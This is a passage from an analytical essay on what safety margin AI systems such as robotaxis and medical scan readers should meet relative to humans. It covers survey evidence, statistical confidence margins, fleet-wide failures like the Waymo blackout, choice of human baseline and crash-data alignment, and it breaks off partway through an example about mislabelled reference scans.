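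Specialists may also ask more of an AI than they achieve themselves. *Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* (Chu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 161 radiologists in late 2020, recruited through a website, a mailing list and social media. Most set the minimum useful sensitivity at 90% or 95%. In earlier studies, radiologists' own sensitivity for pancreatic lesions had ranged from 74% to 96%. A program with 95% sensitivity misses 5 cancers in 100, so its safety ratio is 5.2 against the weakest of those results and 0.8 against the strongest.

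A program can be useful without outperforming a professional. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that even modest accuracy can help by reducing workload or extending care to more people. A patient who would otherwise wait days to speak to a nurse might reasonably accept a program that is no better than the nurse.

### From a stated demand to a threshold

A regulator would need to know that people would give the same answer to a slightly different question before turning any of these numbers into a threshold. The answers in Chu's survey were inconsistent. 55% of the radiologists set the minimum specificity at 95%, but when they ranked several imaginary systems, their favourite had 99% sensitivity and a specificity of only 75%. More of them called a program useful when it raised five false alarms per 100 healthy patients (86%) than when it raised none (73%). Some may have assumed that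 a program with no false alarms must miss cancers.

Shariff's percentile question has a similar problem. The second study explained "safer" as a reduction in a person's lifetime chance of dying in a crash, but then asked respondents what percentage of drivers the car should outperform, which is a different quantity. Nobody can convert a percentile into a safety ratio without knowing how crash risk varies between drivers. The average demand in the third study, to be safer than 79% of drivers, therefore does not mean 79% fewer crashes. That reading would give a safety ratio of 4.8, which is very close to Liu's result, but only by coincidence. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in their first study made the opposite mistake and read the percentage of accidents as a percentile.

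People seem more favorable to AI when asked whether they approve of it than when asked how accurate it must be. In *Understanding AI Acceptance in Healthcare and ‘Glue Ear’ Diagnosis*, a small survey of clinicians and people who use health services, over 77% expressed some approval of AI in health care. A person can approve of medical AI in general and still answer "0" when asked how many heart attacks it may miss.

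What people say can also differ from what they do once a service exists. Shariff and colleagues call this a notable limitation of their results and mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly became comfortable in a self-driving car, and then perhaps too trusting. In Sweden, about one in ten members of the public had already used AI for health advice, and just over seven in ten physicians had tried chat-based tools, although few used them in clinical decisions. Arvidsson and colleagues say many existing systems are less accurate than their respondents required. But behaviour is also an imperfect measure of acceptable risk, as the criticism of Starr's method showed.

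Surveys may also overlook the risk to people outside the car. Shariff's respondents imagined themselves as passengers, but robotaxis can also hit pedestrians and cyclists. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites Hulse and colleagues (2018) as finding that these groups viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. It also cites Agarwal and De Freitas (2024), who found that people prefer less automation for themselves than for others because they think highly of their own driving. A survey of would-be passengers may therefore overstate the safety margin that a cyclist would want.

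Rafe and Das used a nationally representative Pew Research Center survey of Americans to test whether worry about local driving is related to how people rate AI driving. The net effect was close to zero. People who worried more about speeding, drunk driving and distraction in their community were less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their ratings of AI driving relative to human driving. Among people with similar attitudes to AI, those who worried more rated AI driving slightly higher. The study measured worry rather than crash rates, and how well people thought AI would drive rather than how safe they thought it must be. It gives a regulator no reason to assume that residents of a city with dangerous roads would accept a smaller safety margin.

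### Consent as a reason for a margin

A supporter of a safety margin could accept all these criticisms and reply that the public's consent matters in its own right. A pedestrian cannot opt out of sharing a crossing with a robotaxi, so the closest she can come to consenting is through a collective decision about which cars may use the street. If her community will only agree to cars several times safer than human drivers, that condition is legitimate even if some of its members overrate their own driving or dislike machines, because citizens in a democracy do not usually have to prove that their preferences are unbiased for them to count.

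Liu and colleagues take a version of this view, calling the level of acceptable risk "a political matter." They hope their results will inform a public debate but say their model is not meant for immediate regulatory use. They also argue that if regulators allow cars only as safe as human drivers, the cars will still have many crashes, and people may react so strongly that they reject the technology.

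The argument from consent is a good reason to have a safety margin, but the public has to choose its size, and a survey is a poor substitute for that choice. The South Korean participants might revise their answers if they learned that the limit they set for human drivers would rule out ordinary traffic. But when Shariff and colleagues told people that most drivers overrate themselves, those people still set the same standard for self-driving cars, which suggests their preference is more than a mistake about their own driving. That preference doesn't support a multiple of ten, however, and the one approach that produced a multiple for deaths put it at about five.

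In medicine, people can often consent one at a time. If a clinic offers both a nurse and a triage program, a patient who distrusts the program can choose the nurse, so the clinic doesn't need a safety multiple that satisfies everyone. If the program replaces the nurse, the patient, much like the pedestrian, has no such choice. Some patients may also care more about who decides than about the error rate, so a higher safety ratio may not make a program acceptable to them. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 American adults, 62.8% placed the most trust in a physician who made a complex diagnosis alone. Another 26.7% preferred a physician who made the diagnosis and then consulted AI for a second opinion, and 7.8% preferred AI to make the first diagnosis and a physician to check it.

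## The case for a margin against uncertainty

The best argument for a large margin comes from engineering, where designers make things stronger than they expect to need in case they are wrong. Phil Koopman applied this practice to self-driving cars in his 2023 blog post *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer*, where he called for a factor of at least ten.

### Koopman's argument

Koopman's argument starts from the uncertainty about how safe a new kind of car is when it enters service. Fatal crashes are so rare that a developer cannot drive enough miles to measure the death rate beforehand. It has to predict the rate from simulation and other indirect evidence, and the prediction may be too optimistic. The human crash rate used for comparison is also uncertain, because it varies with the place, the road, the vehicle and the driver. If a company aims only to match human drivers and gets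 either estimate slightly wrong, it could deploy a car that is more dangerous than a human driver.

Two of Koopman's other reasons concern what happens after a crash. News outlets give a driverless crash more attention than a similar human one, so each crash damages trust even if the cars are as safe as people. When a person causes a crash, insurance usually pays and the case is limited to the people involved, but if a court finds a defect in a driverless car, the manufacturer may be held responsible for the whole fleet. Koopman also mentions that drivers want a car to drive better than they think they do, which the surveys confirm.

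Koopman argues that these considerations together justify a factor of about 10, which he picks for "being a nice round order of magnitude number". He then argues that a design team should try to build a car that it expects to be 100 times safer than a human driver, because prediction errors and an unexpectedly risky mix of driving could easily make it ten times less safe than predicted. The car would still be ten times safer than a human driver, which is what he hopes for on the road. That remaining factor of 10 allows for the public's expectation of a large improvement and for the bad luck of an early crash.

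A ratio of ten would also make some disputes over the human benchmark less important. Waymo's human benchmark for injury-causing crashes is 3.4 times higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Even if the benchmark were too high by that factor, a car that seemed ten times safer than a human would still be about three times safer.

### Safety factors in steel and software

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a design can handle to the load it is expected to handle. Engineers add this margin to allow for what they don't know. If an engineer expects a cable to carry one tonne and chooses one that can hold two, the safety factor is 2. Koopman says a factor of 2 is common in well-understood areas of engineering. It works for mechanical structures because strength grows with the amount of material, so twice the steel should hold about twice the load.

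Koopman concedes that software has no such relationship. Writing twice as many lines of code doubles the number of defects, which can make a program less reliable. Special techniques can help, he says, but engineers may still disagree about how much. Running the same program on a second computer helps if one computer breaks, but it doesn't protect against programming mistakes, because both computers run the same code.

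The cable engineer can also get her factor of 2 by ordering a thicker cable, but a developer who wants a tenfold safety ratio has to build the AI system and test it to find out what the ratio is. The part of the idea that does carry over to AI is a margin on the evidence. This margin is how far above 1 an estimated ratio must be before anyone should believe that the true ratio is above 1, and it can be calculated.

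### How large a margin the evidence requires

Errors in a ratio tend to be multiplicative, so an estimate is about as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. Statisticians often describe such errors with a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true ratio. The standard deviation of that curve, *s*, measures the uncertainty. Estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction when *s* is 0.42, and by a factor of about 4 when *s* is 1.4.

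A value on a bell curve is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre only 5% of the time, so an estimate will overstate the true ratio by a factor of more than exp(1.645 *s*) only 5% of the time, where exp(*x*) means about 2.718 to the power *x*. Dividing the estimate by this factor gives a 95% confidence lower bound on the true ratio. The lower bound is above 1, which means the system is safer than the human, only if the estimate is greater than exp(1.645 *s*).

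| Spread, *s* | Typical error in the estimate | Estimate needed for 95% confidence that the ratio is above 1 | Estimate needed for 95% confidence that the ratio is above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | factor of 1.2 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.42 | factor of 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.7 | factor of 2 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1.0 | factor of 2.7 | 5.2 | 52 |
| 1.4 | factor of 4.1 | 10 | 100 |

Ten is therefore the right margin when an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four. An error that large is plausible for a new car whose developer has tested it mostly in simulation. The table also reproduces Koopman's figure of 100, since an estimate of 100 with *s* at 1.4 has a lower bound of 10. He does not use this formula, but his guess that errors might make the true figure ten times lower than the estimate gives the same result.

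Once a system has a record, *s* can be much smaller. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization. The researchers counted 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had, a safety ratio of 3.1. Chance variation in a count of *n* crashes gives an *s* of about 1/√*n*. For 64 crashes, that is 1/8, or 0.125, so any estimated ratio above 1.23 would have been enough.

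Chance is only one source of error. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a person would typically report to the police, because they counted only those. Across all companies, they kept an estimated 22% of 736 crashes. If this judgement and other differences between the human and Waymo data add an error with an *s* of 0.3, and that error is independent of chance, the total *s* is the square root of 0.125² + 0.3², or about 0.32. The estimate needed then rises to 1.7, and the ratio of 3.1 is still well above it. Ten times as many miles would lower the requirement only to about 1.6, because more driving does not correct mistakes about which crashes to count.

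In medicine, the larger uncertainty may be whether a result from one hospital holds in another. For the invented scan reader, chance variation in the two counts of missed tumours (4 and 40) gives an *s* of about 0.52, so the estimated ratio of 10 has a lower bound of 4.2. If a second hospital has older scanners and sicker patients, and these differences add an error with an *s* of 1, the lower bound falls to 1.6. Testing the program on the second hospital's scans would reduce this uncertainty directly, so it would be more useful than demanding a program with a higher ratio at the first hospital.

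In his later essay, Koopman points out that any software update, equipment change or expansion into new areas can make past data a worse guide to future safety. After a major update, *s* goes back up, so the developer needs either a larger margin or new evidence.

The formula assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but Koopman suspects that engineers' errors lean toward optimism. If a developer's estimates are typically twice the true ratio, the required estimate doubles, whatever *s* is. The required estimate also depends on the choice of 95% confidence. With *s* at 1.4, 90% confidence requires an estimate of 6, and 99% requires 26. A city that allows a few dozen cars and watches them closely might reasonably accept less confidence than a country that allows a million.

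### Counting uncertainty twice

A fixed threshold of ten sets the same margin for every system, however strong or weak its evidence. This is too strict for a system with a long record and too lenient for one with almost none. With *s* at 1.8, for example, an estimate must exceed 19 to establish parity, so a system with an estimate of 15 would pass the threshold without establishing parity.

A regulator can make this worse by requiring 95% confidence that the ratio is above ten. If it chose ten because the true ratio might be lower than the estimate, the confidence requirement already accounts for that. The last column of the table shows the effect of combining the two. With *s* at 0.42, a system needs an estimated ratio of 20, although an estimate of 2 would be enough to show that it is safer than the human.

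Waymo's ratio of 19 for serious-injury crashes, for example, rests on only about 3 crashes. If we allow only for chance in that count, the lower bound on the ratio is about 7.5, so the cars would fail a test that required 95% confidence in a ratio of ten, even though they are far safer than the human benchmark on the same figures.

Requiring 95% confidence that a system is ten times safer doesn't count uncertainty twice if the factor of ten was chosen for a different reason. Families for Safe Streets, for instance, wants a tenfold reduction because it considers the present number of road deaths unacceptable. A regulator who shares that goal could fairly ask a company to prove it has met it. Supporters of the goal then have to defend it as a public safety target, not as a margin against uncertainty.

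Koopman mostly keeps the two purposes separate, using one factor of ten for errors in prediction and another for what people expect. They overlap when the first crash happens early by bad luck, because he includes that chance event in the factor for expectations.

### Growth in use

A safety ratio compares rates of harm, but people may care more about total harm, which is the rate multiplied by the amount of use. If an AI system is ten times safer and people use it ten times as much, total harm stays the same. Total harm falls only if the ratio is larger than the growth in use.

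Only growth in the whole activity counts here. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling. If every passenger would otherwise have taken a car with a human driver, the switch to a safer driver reduced the total number of accidents. If some would have stayed at home or taken a bus, the comparison is less favourable. Koopman warns that cheap robotaxi rides could increase travel enough to raise total deaths even if the cars are moderately safer than human drivers, and that cars only as safe as human drivers are more dangerous per passenger-mile than mass transit. He would rather count deaths per person than per mile.

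The possibility that people will travel more justifies a margin, but probably a small one for driving. If robotaxis became so cheap that people travelled twice as far by car, making cars twice as safe per mile would keep total harm the same. Travel would have to increase tenfold to cancel out a tenfold safety improvement, and people have limited time to travel. The additional trips also benefit the people who take them.

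Use can grow much faster in medicine, where a program can read another scan at almost no cost. The hypothetical scan reader raised 600 false alarms in 10,000 scans, compared with the radiologists' 300. If a health service used it to screen ten times as many people, it would raise 6,000 false alarms, each of which might lead to a biopsy. But if nobody would otherwise have scanned a patient, a missed tumour leaves her no worse off, unless the false all-clear persuades her to ignore symptoms.

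### Faults that every copy shares

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas human drivers make mistakes one at a time. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each is stuck for one hour in every thousand. If they get stuck independently, about one is stuck at any moment, and traffic goes around it. If they get stuck because of a shared fault, the average is the same, but all 1,000 stop together for an hour. Making the fleet ten times more reliable would make the shared failure ten times rarer, but each failure would still stop all 1,000 cars.

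Something close to this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car waits for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, but they became a hazard once hundreds of cars used them.

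Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended service at 5:55. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though it says ordinary traffic caused some of them. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026) describes more serious effects. It reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. (The authority also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing indicates that this figure counts stops, not cars.) At a hearing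 in March, Waymo apologized but would not say how many remote operators it had for each car.

None of this affects a safety ratio based on crashes. A patient can die because an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, but nobody records the death as a robotaxi crash. Shared failures are also likely to coincide with emergencies, because a disaster puts every car in the same unusual situation. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

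On 31 March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suddenly stopped on the streets of Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, says no injuries were reported, although videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the stopped cars. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the most likely cause was a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system. If so, the cars would have stopped even if their driving software had been excellent. China suspended new robotaxi permits in April and has since resumed issuing them in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

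US recall records illustrate how every copy of a driving system can share the same fault. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might drive onto flooded roads. The report published by NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, covers 3,791 driving systems and lists the defect in 100% of them. An earlier report from NHTSA (2025) also lists a defect in 100% of 3,067 systems, which ran software that Waymo released between August and November 2025.

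Shared software has the advantage that one update can correct every car, which isn't possible with human drivers, but the update has to work. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo updated its software after the flooding recall, then had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street. In November, it paused service in San Francisco because cars were stopping in flooded intersections.

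### Harms with no human counterpart

If people almost never cause a particular harm, the human rate is close to zero, so the safety ratio is too, however rarely the system causes that harm. No multiple of the human rate makes sense as a threshold for a failure like a hundred self-driving cars waiting for permission to cross an intersection, because human drivers don't wait for permission.

On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on a California freeway tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, weaving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway because a police car swerving with its lights on was obviously not there to race. He thinks Waymo's cars are very good in normal conditions but have trouble with the unexpected. A crash record gathered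 mostly in normal conditions contains little information about how they handle the unexpected.

A margin provides some protection against harms that nobody has measured. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries, and a system with a ratio of 2 causes 50 of the same kind. New kinds of harm could cause as many as 50 more injuries before the system became worse than human drivers overall. A ratio of 5 allows for 80, a ratio of 10 for 90 and a ratio of 100 for 99. Most of the protection comes from the first few multiples. Raising the ratio from 5 to 10 allows for only 10 more injuries, so a regulator worried about new kinds of harm would gain more by looking for them than by raising the threshold.

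### Liability and public reaction

Koopman's remaining reasons are that a large margin would protect a company in court and in the news. These might lead a company to set itself a high target, but a regulator has less reason to enforce one for the company's benefit. Recent events also suggest that a high ratio gives limited protection. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". The state cited the traffic break and an incident the day before, when three of the cars had driven into a construction zone. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. Less than two months before the ban, it had announced that its cars had 20 times fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

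The construction zones were a known problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo had stopped using freeways in May partly because of them, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned in July. California was responding to a specific fault that had come back, and a better average safety record would not have resolved its concern. Koopman notes in his later essay that regulators likewise usually order recalls over an identified behaviour or malfunction, and rarely over an unexplained high crash rate. A company could therefore have a ratio of 10 or 100 and still face a recall of its entire fleet.

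The same essay sets a much lower standard for average safety than the 2023 post. Koopman now writes that once a car is no worse on average than comparable human drivers, deployment should not wait for further improvement on that measure. Instead, he adds separate requirements, including that the cars have no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to a recall. A fleet that kept driving into construction zones would fail these requirements even if it were 100 times safer than human drivers on average. He has not given up the tenfold figure altogether, since he also contributed to the Families for Safe Streets framework, which uses it as a threshold.

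## Which human the AI is compared with

Koopman's later standard, that a car should be no worse on average than comparable human drivers, does not specify which drivers are comparable. In an invented city, residents drive 100 million miles a year and have 400 injury-causing crashes, an average of 4 per million miles. Drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers cover 10 million of those miles and have 160 of the crashes. Everyone else has 240 crashes in 90 million miles, or 2.7 per million. The city's taxi drivers, who know the streets, have 2 per million. A new robotaxi company's cars have 0.4 per million.

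| Human baseline | Injury-causing crashes per million miles | Robotaxi's safety ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers | 16 | 40 |
| All drivers | 4 | 10 |
| Sober, attentive drivers | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Taxi drivers | 2 | 5 |

All four ratios are correct, but they suit different decisions. A sober woman choosing between driving her own car and taking a robotaxi should use the ratio of 6.7. A council estimating how many injuries robotaxis would prevent needs to know whose driving the robotaxis would replace. If taxis would otherwise have covered 90% of the robotaxis' miles and drunk drivers the other 10%, the baseline is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 16 = 3.4 crashes per million miles, and the ratio is 8.5.

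Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the areas where it operates, because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo. It accepts that a comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers could be informative, but says that no public data cover those drivers' crashes and miles. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, tried to fill that gap with studies of two ride-hail fleets. The smaller study was more precise, but together they covered only 5.6 million miles. At Waymo's San Francisco benchmark of 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance. Studies of this size can measure how often ride-hail drivers have minor crashes, but not how often they seriously hurt someone.

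### The driver who never looks away

Sober, attentive driving is even harder to measure. A police report may show that a driver was drunk, but a glance at a phone often goes unrecorded. Nobody records how many miles people drive drunk without crashing. Attention also varies within a trip, so everyone's mileage includes both attentive and inattentive stretches.

One possible solution is to record ordinary driving and subtract the risky behaviour. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues doubt that this works, because people adapt. They cite a 2019 study by Flannagan and colleagues, which found that drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting. Putting the phone away therefore reduced crash risk by less than a comparison with ideal driving would suggest.

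Scanlon's team, all of whom worked at Waymo, used a simulated driver as their benchmark instead of a crash rate. They called it NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. A conflict is a situation that requires urgent braking or swerving to prevent a crash. NIEON responds as an ordinary person would when sober, awake and looking the right way, but it does so every time, which no real driver can.

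The model must include an estimate of how quickly such a person would respond. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that response time is measured from when events violate the driver's expectations. NIEON responds quickly when the car ahead brakes hard, because the surprise is immediate, and takes longer when a conflict develops gradually. A single fixed reaction time would make the simulated human too slow in sudden emergencies and too fast in gradual ones. Waymo can fit the response timing to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

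Scanlon's team tested the NIEON model on reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with Waymo's software, and found 16 cases in which the software still ended up in a conflict. The software avoided a collision in 12 of those cases, while NIEON avoided a collision in 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

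These results give two very different safety ratios. The software left 7% of the original risk, so its ratio against the drivers in the real crashes is about 14. NIEON left 16%, so the software's ratio against an attentive driver is 2.3. The first ratio overstates the software's advantage, because the researchers chose cases in which the human drivers had failed to avoid a fatal crash. The second is based on 16 cases, in which the software had 4 collisions and NIEON had 6, so two more collisions by the software would have made the counts equal.

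NIEON also enters each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, which isolates the emergency response the researchers wanted to test. But a real attentive driver might have arrived faster, or seen the trouble coming and slowed down earlier. The 2.3 figure therefore measures how well the software handles emergencies and cannot be used as a crash rate.

Waymo can also make its simulated human, NIEON, better or worse. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company sets how strict its tests are by adjusting NIEON's response time, which is much like choosing a percentile of human drivers. A quicker NIEON lowers the software's ratio even if the software stays the same.

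Waymo (2026) has since introduced a more complete model called ReD, for Reference Driver, which also simulates how a driver anticipates trouble before an emergency begins, updates beliefs about what other road users intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo describes ReD as "careful and competent", a phrase that also matters to regulators. According to the competing-interests statement in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the research behind ReD, Waymo employed four of the researchers and paid for part of the work at Delft University of Technology. A company that builds both the AI and the human model it is compared with could be tempted to model a mediocre driver. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least check how well the model drives.

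### The same car in two cities

The human baseline also varies by place, as Waymo's injury-crash figures for Phoenix and San Francisco showed. The gap between the two cities is even wider for serious-injury crashes. Waymo's current human benchmark for these is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A car that had 0.02 such crashes per million miles in both cities would be 5 times safer than human drivers in Phoenix and 19.5 times safer than those in San Francisco.

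A company with such cars could change its overall ratio by moving them. If it drove 80% of its miles in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco, the combined benchmark would be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.158, and the ratio would be 7.9. If it moved cars until 80% of its miles were in San Francisco, the benchmark would rise to 0.332 and the ratio to 16.6, putting the company over the tenfold threshold without making its cars any safer.

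In Waymo's March 2026 figures, the human benchmark was 0.12 in Phoenix and 0.44 in San Francisco. The benchmark for a single city can also change. Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there, since dense areas generally have more crashes. As the cars spread into quieter neighbourhoods, the benchmark falls, even if people drive as they did before. The weighting is still better than a citywide or national average, which would compare the cars with people driving on very different streets.

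### Matching the two crash records

After choosing the drivers and the city, a researcher still has to compare two crash records that different people compiled for different purposes. Experts from universities, insurers and the industry met in Washington in January 2024 to discuss how to do this. A year later, some of them published fifteen recommendations, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation checklist (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*). Many of these concern alignment, which means counting the same kinds of crashes over the same kind of driving.

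Unreported crashes are among the biggest obstacles to comparing robotaxis with human drivers. US robotaxi companies must report any crash that causes injury or property damage, however minor, while human drivers often leave without calling the police. Waymo cites government estimates that 60% of human property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If police hear about 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true number is 100 / 68, or about 1.47, times the reported number.

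Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for injury-causing crashes, which raises the safety ratio from 3.8 to 5.6. But the correction is a national estimate, and under-reporting may vary from place to place. The ratio would be 4.8 if 20% of these crashes went unreported in Waymo's cities, and 6.4 if 40% did. Waymo makes no correction for serious-injury crashes, so if some of those go unreported, its ratio for them is too low.

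For minor crashes, the correction for unreported human crashes affects the comparison more than the driving does. If 60% of crashes go unreported, the human count has to be multiplied by 2.5. Elsewhere in the same material, Waymo gives the share as 69.7%, which would mean multiplying by 3.3. It is also unclear which robotaxi crashes belong in the comparison. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

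Scanlon and colleagues therefore favour outcomes that both records capture directly, such as whether an airbag deployed. Even a visible outcome, such as whether a car was towed, can mislead, because a robotaxi may need a tow truck after a light bump that damages its sensors, when a person could have driven an ordinary car home.

Another mistake is to count crashes for people but crashed vehicles for the AI. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. Nationally, the rate of crashed vehicles per mile is 1.8 times the rate of crashes per mile. A robotaxi company's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in, so it should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles. Using the human crash rate instead would make people look 1.8 times safer than they are, and an AI that was ten times safer than people would appear only 5.6 times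 safer.

An automated system can appear safer than human drivers just because it is used on safer roads. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on city streets, and drive the same number of miles on each, for an average of 2.5. A system that is used only on freeways, and crashes as often as people do there, has a rate of 1, so it appears 2.5 times safer when compared with the average for all roads. The same comparison understates the safety of a robotaxi that stays on city streets. If it has 0.4 crashes per million miles, it is 10 times safer than people on the same streets but appears only 6.3 times safer when compared with the all-road average.

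Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways from the human benchmark. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets in several US cities, so researchers can assess each kind of driving on its own.

Waymo does not adjust the human benchmark for time of day. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages and don't show how many miles people drove at each hour. The benchmark and the resulting safety ratio are too low if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and too high if they do a smaller share.

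Some of an AI's advantage may also come from the car, since newer cars often have better safety features whoever drives them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analyzed insurance claims and found that Waymo's robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, a ratio of 12.5. Compared with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction was 90%, a ratio of 10. The same change of baseline lowered the ratio for property damage claims from 8.3 to 7.1. A city that expects people to replace their old cars anyway should use the newer ones as its baseline.

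Where researchers can't remove a bias, Scanlon and colleagues recommend that they show how much it could change the result, or make a conservative assumption that understates the AI's safety. Conservative assumptions are sensible when testing whether the cars are safer than people at all, but in a tenfold test they can add up to a hidden extra margin. If three of them each lowered the measured ratio by 20%, cars that were really ten times safer than people would appear only 5.1 times safer.

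### Which doctor, and under what conditions

Comparing AI with humans is easier in medicine than in driving, because a program and a radiologist can read the same scans, so researchers don't have to match streets or estimate miles. But studies of pancreatic lesions cited by Chu and colleagues showed that radiologists differ widely.

The rate at which two experts disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two radiologists each decide whether 1,000 scans show cancer, and they disagree on 80. One of them must be wrong each time, so they have made at least 80 errors in 2,000 readings, an average of 4%. The true rate is higher if they are both wrong about some of the same scans.

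The standard is higher if the AI is compared with several people working together. Suppose each radiologist is wrong about 5% of scans, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three is wrong only when at least two of them are, so its error rate is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. A program with an error rate of 0.5% is ten times better than one of these radiologists but less than one and a half times better than the three together. Real radiologists tend to find the same scans difficult, so a real panel would improve on a single radiologist by less than this. Still, a screening service that already has two people read every scan should compare the program with the pair.

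The people an AI is compared with in a study may not be the people who would otherwise do the work. Suppose a program misses 2% of fractures, specialists miss 4% and the junior doctors on a night shift miss 12%. The specialists miss twice as many fractures as the program, and the junior doctors miss six times as many. A study that used only specialists would therefore understate the program's value to an emergency department staffed by junior doctors at night. The department should also measure its doctors' miss rate before they start using the program, because relying on it may weaken their own skills.

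The same doctor can perform differently in a study and in a clinic. A screening clinic may see a few cancers in 1,000 patients, but researchers often put far more in a test set so that they don't need tens of thousands of scans. A radiologist who expects many cancers may flag more scans. In a study, she may also lack the patient's history and earlier images, and she knows that her mistakes won't hurt anyone. In a clinic, she has that information but also interruptions and a queue. Here is how the setting could change the result for an invented radiologist and program.

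| | Radiologist in the clinic | Radiologist in the study | Program in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, per 100 cancers | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms, per 100 healthy patients | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Program's ratio for missed cancers | 4 | 2 | |
| Program's ratio for false alarms | 0.6 | 1.5 | |

In the study, the program finds more cancers than she does and raises fewer false alarms. In the clinic, its advantage in finding cancers is larger, but it raises more false alarms than she does. Hospital staff who had read only the study would not expect those extra false alarms.

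### When the answer key is wrong

Any count of errors depends on the reference standard, which can also contain errors. If experts label the scans, some labels will be wrong, and a program that gives the right answer on one of those scans will be counted as wrong.

Take 10,000 scans and a yes-or-no question. A human reader's true error rate is 5%, the program's is 0.5%, and 1% of the labels are wrong. The true safety ratio is 10. If the wrong labels are unrelated to anyone's mistakes, the counts work out as follows:

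- **Human reader.** She makes 500 errors. About 5 of them fall on scans with wrong labels, so they match the label and count as correct. That leaves 495. She also answers 95 mislabelled scans correctly, and these count as errors. The total is 590, an apparent error rate of 5.9%.
- **Program.** It makes 50 errors, of which about 49.5 still count. It also answers about 99.5 mislabelled scans correctly. The total is 149, an apparent error rate of about 1.5%.

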